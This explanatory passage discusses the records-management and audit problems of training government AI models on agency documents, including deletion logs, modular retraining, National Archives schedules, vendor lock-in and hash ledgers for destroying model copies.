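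A log's keeper can delete an entry's text and keep its hash, but a model's weights are useful because they retain content, and the model may repeat parts of its training documents. A deletion log can't fix this, because it could accurately record that the agency erased document d₁ from its document store on May 3 while the model could still answer questions about d₁.

The agency could divide the documents among 20 small add-on modules and train each separately. A purge would then require retraining only one module, about a twentieth of the work. The agency could also keep any data with a deletion date in a searchable store, where the model can read it without being trained on it.

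Training also removes evidence that an auditor would otherwise have. When software retrieves the six documents to answer A17's question, the log can list them, but when the model answers from its weights, there are no retrieved documents to log. A17 might receive facts from a report that A17 has no right to read, and neither A17 nor the auditor could tell where they came from. A tamper-evident list of the training documents could prove that the report was in the training data, but not that it influenced this answer.

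The National Archives treats copies of agency records used for training as likely federal records, but its general schedules don't yet cover data kept only to train AI. An agency needs a specific schedule before it can destroy such data, so it may have to keep the training copies for now, even if it has stopped using the model.

Training a model on secrets would also make it harder to change suppliers. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But a model trained on secrets would combine the company's weights with the government's information, so the company couldn't take it back, and the government would lose what the model had learned if it erased it. If the Pentagon ordered the model destroyed, someone would have to find every copy, including those saved weekly during training. A ledger that listed each copy by its hash, with two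 witnesses to the erasure, would record the destruction without revealing the contents, much as the Navy's ledger does for keys.
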